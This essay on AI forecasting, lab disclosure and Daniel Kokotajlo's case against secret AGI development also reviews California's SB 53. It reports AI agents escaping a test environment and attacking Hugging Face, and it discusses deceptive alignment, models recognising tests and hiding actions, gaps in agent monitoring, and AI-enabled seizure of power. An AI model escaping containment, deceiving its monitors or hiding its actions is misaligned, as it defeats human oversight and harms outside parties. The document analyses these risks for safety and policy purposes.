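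Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they changed their forecasts, even though they couldn't read its best evidence. They study this question for a living, so their reliance on the report is fairly strong evidence that the pace is hard to see from outside.

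Mowshowitz wasn't surprised. He argues that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. He sees the problem more as outsiders not believing the companies than as the companies hiding the acceleration.

### What the companies' own figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that its agents completed about 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026)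 reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models.

Anthropic says its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well humans oversee the company's agents and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic acknowledges there that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations.

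None of these figures is an AI R&D progress multiplier, though some are easy to mistake for one. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times faster at their own work with the best internal model. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be compatible with progress only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

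For overall progress to become twice as fast while training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of AI's contribution is uncertain. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises the figure needed today to perhaps 10 times. This matches the staff's own estimate, which is encouraging, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the calculation depends on a deliberately simple model.

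| Measure | Figure | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's benchmark estimate | 1.9 times the earlier rate | How quickly Anthropic's models improve, including unreleased ones | Open-ended work, and how much of the speedup AI caused |
| OpenAI's success rate | 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks | Whether agents finish real research jobs | How much those jobs speed up the whole company |
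| OpenAI's agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | How much work agents put in | Whether the work is any good |
| Anthropic's share of research led by Claude | 26 percent | How far AI has taken over from humans | Whether research is going faster as a result |
| Anthropic staff polls | About 12 times | How much faster people feel | Time spent waiting for experiments, and people's misjudgements |

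OpenAI warns that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as quickly as the company's figures on agent use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, which are the ones outsiders can test.

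### Is AI 2027 ahead of schedule or far behind?

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75 percent in July as more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

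Individual results varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks AIs could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also couldn't tell whether any company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Their best guess was no, but they had "extremely wide uncertainty". Companies can therefore already keep private something as basic as the size of a training run.

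Reality could be at 75 percent of the scenario's pace in July and five months ahead of it in November because the two comparisons measure different things. The 75 percent figure averages many measures, including benchmark scores, revenue and valuations, and covers 2025. The November comparison concerns only how much AI speeds up research at one company in late 2026. AI research could speed up early even if the products, revenue and benchmark scores in the story arrived late.

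Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks AI 2027 is much further off than either comparison suggests. Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google on their agents' performance on real work inside the companies to estimate how long a task can be before agents fail more than 20 percent of the time. The original AI 2027 scenario implies task lengths 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's. The article separately compares OpenAI's central figure, about 12 minutes, with a frontier estimate of 26.7 hours derived from benchmarks, which is 133 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts imply.

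Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messy. This seriously weakens any inference from benchmark scores to an intelligence explosion, and METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. But the success rate on real work is also a flawed measure. OpenAI reports that researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Some of the jobs may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. And an agent that fails a fifth of the time can still speed up research a lot if its failures are easy to spot and the work is easy to retry.

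Naam and METR are also looking at different companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. One possible reply is that Anthropic is far ahead, but nobody outside the company can settle this without more of its data. Naam calls the redactions "irresponsible" for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Those who think AI 2027 is too fast and those who now think it was too slow both depend on what a few companies decide to publish.

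### Exposure by accident

In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 from a leaked memo. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents revealed itself by breaking out of a testing environment and attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response. According to Kahn, evidence emerged in early September that a different swarm had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

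Accidents like these are hard to keep quiet because the victims are outside the company and have no reason to protect its secrets. If the company's monitoring has gaps, it may itself learn late, or from someone else, what its agents have done. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring of internal agents that OpenAI had in place up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

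But an accident mostly reveals that the agents exist and can do damage, not how quickly the company is building better ones. A more capable system might also be better at avoiding accidents, or at hiding them, as Agent-4 and Agent-5 do in the story.

### Hiding the explosion, its speed and its dangers

A company would probably struggle to hide that an intelligence explosion was happening at all, at least in its early stages. OpenAI has publicly set a date for its goal of building an automated researcher. Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company would meet this threshold if progress were twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI were plausibly the reason. She thinks Anthropic has already met it. OpenBrain's rivals and the public could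 learn this much from the news in 2026.

Hiding the speed is much easier. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and said it might plausibly have exceeded that. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement could be literally true and still give people the wrong impression. If the multiplier were rising as quickly as it does in AI 2027, even a perfectly candid report would be badly out of date within a few months.

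Whether the systems are safe may be the easiest thing to hide, because the company might not know and it chooses what evidence to show. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model of the company's, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's sample size and questions. It thought the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests since the model's release had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key domains, and partly because there were no public reports that the model had automated any such domain. If a model stays inside the company, outsiders may have no test results of their own, and a lack of public reports would be very weak evidence.

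## Why Kokotajlo calls secret AGI training unsafe and unethical

Kokotajlo published his case against secrecy on April 18, 2025, about two weeks after AI 2027 came out, though he had drafted it a year earlier. He argues that a small group working in secret would probably build a misaligned superhuman system without realising it. He adds that if the group did get alignment right, it would hold more power than any group ever has.

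### How a few people end up deciding

Company leaders will want secrecy because they expect publicity to cause a backlash and make competitors race harder. Privately, they may also fear that someone will shut them down or slow them. Kokotajlo therefore expects the disclosure gap to grow as companies approach AGI.

In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo argues that even project leaders working against humanity's interests would tell the White House about the project. If they hid it from the President and an employee exposed it, he might shut it down. If they had already asked him to help keep the technology away from China, his first thought about the whistleblower would be "Traitor!" The President couldn't judge the safety evidence himself, and every outside expert he consulted would be another possible leak.

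So far the real White House has been a less dependable protector than Kokotajlo predicted. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), the Commerce Department used a rarely used authority against Anthropic in June 2026, and the administration's approach to advanced models is "ad hoc and unpredictable". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The executive branch is involved, as Kokotajlo predicted, but it can obstruct a company as well as shield it. Senators complaining about the process from outside fit his prediction better.

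Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for finding out whether the newest systems are aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Many of these decisions aren't purely technical. They include whether the security team should be allowed to use the AI to identify employees who might be leaking, whose side the AI should take if the government and the company disagree, and whether it is worth delaying the project to build a less powerful system whose thoughts people can monitor.

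### Why one hidden failure could be enough

If a model often invents references, users will notice and complain. But some alignment failures make a system try to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem. A model that wants something its developers didn't intend, and knows they would retrain it if they found out, has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs to. Once it is more capable than its overseers and has broad access to the company's systems, a single failure like this could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects at least a few such failures in a hurried, largely automated project.

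Even a project that is good at detecting such failures might miss some. Suppose it has ten of them and a 90 percent chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since a test that misses one will probably miss similar ones, but the example shows why a high chance of catching each failure isn't very reassuring.

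In a footnote, Kokotajlo lists five types of misalignment:

1. The system has some goals it shouldn't have and lacks some it should.
2. It has the right goals, but they don't survive a change in circumstances.
3. Its concepts differ from its creators' in ways that turn out to matter.
4. It has exactly the intended goals, but they have catastrophic side effects that its creators didn't foresee.
5. It reflects the vices of creators who were selfish or reckless.

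His rough probabilities don't match this list. They run from "Type 0" to "type 6", neither of which he defines, and they add up to 95 percent. He gives alignment 15 percent and misalignment 80 percent if type 6 means full alignment, or 35 and 60 percent if type 0 does. Misalignment is the most likely outcome on both readings, as he claims, but the numbers are too muddled to support a more precise conclusion.

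Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the premise that developers can be wrong about alignment. Kokotajlo said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently gone through alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. He expects such failures to become harder to spot, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking and therefore at hiding what they have done.

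Secrecy makes this worse by limiting who can examine the systems. Kokotajlo thinks openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety evidence, studying the models and improving alignment techniques. The gain in safety would probably be smaller than that. If a model can recognise a test, outsiders who repeat the test will get the same misleading result. They would help more by inventing different tests. They would also have less incentive than the company's leaders to believe that everything is fine.

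### The argument about power

If Kokotajlo is wrong about alignment and the secret project produces a system that does what its controllers want, they could tell it to help them take over the US government and later the world. Kokotajlo hopes they would hand power back democratically, but he also worries about smaller temptations. For example, leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear prosecution if they gave up control, and ask their AIs how to avoid it.

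This argument holds even if the safety argument fails. It becomes more pressing if alignment is easy, because a system that reliably obeys a few people gives them more power than one that ignores them. Someone who thinks AI takeover is unlikely still has a reason to oppose secrecy.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project essay thinks openness would not prevent the concentration of power. The commenter argues that whoever chooses the system's goals has the power, and that telling the President would just move that power to the President. If the developers tried to set up a democratic process, the government could take it over, or the process could produce nearly random results, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of a whole population.

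This is a good objection to the idea that transparency would be sufficient, but Kokotajlo doesn't claim that it would be. He concedes that the same "tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions, and argues only that with transparency they would hear a wider range of views and find it harder to seize power unnoticed. That seems right, but only if somebody outside the group can still act on what transparency reveals.

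### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

Kokotajlo says the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because it feared losing its funding. AI companies get much of their money from investors and customers, so Congress has less direct control over their funding. Congress can still regulate them, which gives their leaders a similar motive for secrecy. Unlike the Manhattan Project, however, AI companies also have reasons to advertise their progress, because they need to attract investors and customers.

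Kokotajlo notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and he expects the Chinese government to learn about a secret AGI project too. Much of his case rests on this comparison, because it implies that secrecy would mostly keep out the people who could provide oversight. That's plausible, but one historical case is limited evidence. Another LessWrong commenter points out that some of the scientists wanted to stop any one country from dictating to the rest. Spying for the Soviet Union served that goal in a way that telling Congress wouldn't have. AI researchers may have different motives, although China could also rely on hacking. A rival gains much less from knowing that a project exists than from getting its methods.

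The third comparison is with the first atomic test, which some physicists worried would ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo predicts equally high-stakes arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

The physicists got the right answer in a small, secret group, but they had well-understood laws of nature to work with. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting which goals a neural network will have after training, and they can't yet measure those goals reliably. Kokotajlo contrasts this with SpaceX, which simulates its rockets in detail and still sees them blow up, then fixes the problem and tries again. An AGI project would have worse predictions and might not get another try. This difference from the physicists' case supports his argument,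 because the less anyone can calculate, the more the decision depends on judgement and the more useful outside criticism becomes.

### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. He thought the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first.

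Kokotajlo now thinks the race is largely happening anyway, and rivals will go roughly as fast as they can whether or not a company announces its milestones. He also has less trust in a supposedly responsible company that wins the race, because even good people would be tempted to abuse their power in the chaos. If a serious slowdown requires countries to coordinate, hiding the danger from most of them doesn't help.

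The weak point is that rivals can be trying as hard as possible and still not know what to work on. One LessWrong commenter argued that publishing internal results, giving outsiders access and letting employees talk freely would show other US companies and open-weight projects (which publish their trained models) which research to pursue. This openness could also help them raise money and let them train their own models on the leading model's answers.

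Another commenter replied that this explains why no company would want to disclose alone, but doesn't show that requiring every company to disclose would make the world less safe. The important question is whether companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind. The commenter also thought that people in the industry and investors already know roughly what is happening, while the wider public can dismiss it as hype unless a more credible source confirms it. The exchange ended with some agreement that transparency would probably increase spending on safety. The disagreement mostly depends on how much transparency would speed up competitors, and nobody had a good estimate of that.

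Misuse is easier to deal with. Kokotajlo wants to keep the weights secure and let outside researchers use the models through a heavily monitored connection. Commenters suggested automatic filters and human checks on about 0.1 percent of conversations. These measures wouldn't eliminate the risk, especially of biological weapons, but they're far safer than publishing the weights.

As for China, Kokotajlo thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm from openness. Chinese spies would probably learn most of the published information anyway, and an argument about why a model is safe doesn't help anyone build it faster. This answer is strong for safety documents but weaker for detailed capability results, because a rival could use them to learn which approaches are worth copying.

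As a compromise, Kokotajlo proposes that the public should know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise the people making decisions about them. He thinks scientists should be able to study those systems and challenge the company's safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. He also thinks the weights should be kept from terrorists.

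*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research primer from the same month, starts from the same two dangers but differs on who should know. It proposes giving detailed information about internal systems to cleared staff and selected government agencies, which could veto some decisions in high-stakes cases. The public would get at most a high-level outline, partly to avoid encouraging a race. This would leak less to competitors, but it does little about Kokotajlo's worry that the executive branch will be part of the small group keeping the secret.

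### From pledges to total transparency

Kokotajlo's modest first proposal in 2025 was that CEOs should say publicly that a secret intelligence explosion, if one is possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to attempt it. CEOs could easily make such a promise, but it would be hard to enforce. One LessWrong commenter added that a misaligned system would benefit from secrecy and might persuade the CEOs to abandon their promise.

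Kokotajlo wanted commitments and regulations that would make a secret explosion impossible without obviously violating them. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results on all the important measures and give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to every model it was still using internally. It would also keep a public safety case up to date and let employees criticise the safety case online without approval. He also recommended transparency proposals he had made with Dean Ball.

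By July 2026, Kokotajlo wanted much more transparency. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published as the scenario *AI 2040*, includes "total research transparency" under a deal between the United States and China. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said companies should publish almost everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters, but keep customers' conversations private. Roughly, anyone could see what a company's own researchers see and run the same experiments. The model weights would remain secret, even from the researchers.

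This goes well beyond his 2025 compromise because it would make the algorithms public. The deal makes that less reckless. If both countries limit how quickly anyone can improve AI, a leaked method does less damage, and companies have less reason to develop a dangerous method that their competitors would immediately get too. Without such limits, publishing everything could speed up the whole field. The authors give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

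A METR staff member writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence supports the idea, having seen how limited outside reviews are. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance and couldn't ask them to describe their training process in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. But the writer also warns that total transparency would practically wipe out the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. METR expects to have to settle for more limited transparency based on outside audits.

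The plan's very rough guess is that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed facilities. The plan accepts the extra leakage because it treats bad government decisions as a greater concern than secret projects using the leaked methods.

A commenter on the plan's announcement raised the harder problem that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that someone could build superintelligence on modest hardware. Controlling the big data centres wouldn't help then, so the commenter would restrict publication instead. Someone on the project's side replied that this might be worth doing with enough political support, but would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another participant noted that if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, each could secretly run it. Neither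 reply solves the problem, and how serious it is depends on how much AI progress will keep needing enormous computing power.

Kokotajlo's requests to the Senate on September 30, 2026 were much easier to carry out. He asked for dramatically more transparency, complaining that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He also asked that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power they use for AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10 percent. The rest could go to customers and safety research. Limiting compute is a useful backup for transparency because it would slow an intelligence explosion even if nobody acted on what companies disclosed. It also wouldn't require China's agreement first. In the July interview, Kokotajlo said he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then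 invite China to do the same.

### What companies can legally keep secret

The main requirements of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report on a new model's risks when they deploy it, but the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. OpenBrain would therefore have to publish a report for Agent-3-mini but not for Agent-2, Agent-3 or Agent-4.

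A company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the public can't obtain them through the state's records law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the bill, lists late amendments that removed these assessments from public disclosure and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

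| Information about an unreleased model | What the public gets under SB 53 | What California gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the company manages risks from internal use | A published framework, possibly with redactions | The same framework |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Nothing | A confidential summary |
| Critical safety incidents | Anonymised, combined information once a year from 2027 | A report within 15 days |
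| The model's existence and test results | Nothing | Only what the risk summary includes |
| How much the model speeds up AI research | Nothing | Only what the risk summary includes |

A company can therefore legally build a far better model and use it to accelerate its research without telling the public. The law does prohibit the company from making materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

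SB 53 would also do little to protect the whistleblower in AI 2027. It protects employees who work on serious risks when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not when they go to a newspaper. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and OpenBrain has a defence contract with its own security rules. The company might have had to report Agent-4 if it could show that the model was deceiving its monitors and materially increasing catastrophic risk, but its evidence was still ambiguous in September.

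AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with newer ones in New York and Illinois, which also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Stix and colleagues interpret the EU's AI Act as possibly covering systems that a developer puts into service for its own use, but a non-binding passage in the Act appears to exempt systems used only for scientific research.

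Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September 2026 that none of those bills had reached the House floor. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The think tank IFP wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated AI research, which comes closer to the information missing from SB 53.

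Three more ambitious federal bills were under discussion by December. Hashim and colleagues report that all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but that alone wouldn't affect a system a company keeps for itself. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on internal use by placing government evaluators inside the companies. They could tell officials about an unreleased system, but the public would still depend on the government to publish their findings. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so they wouldn't begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.
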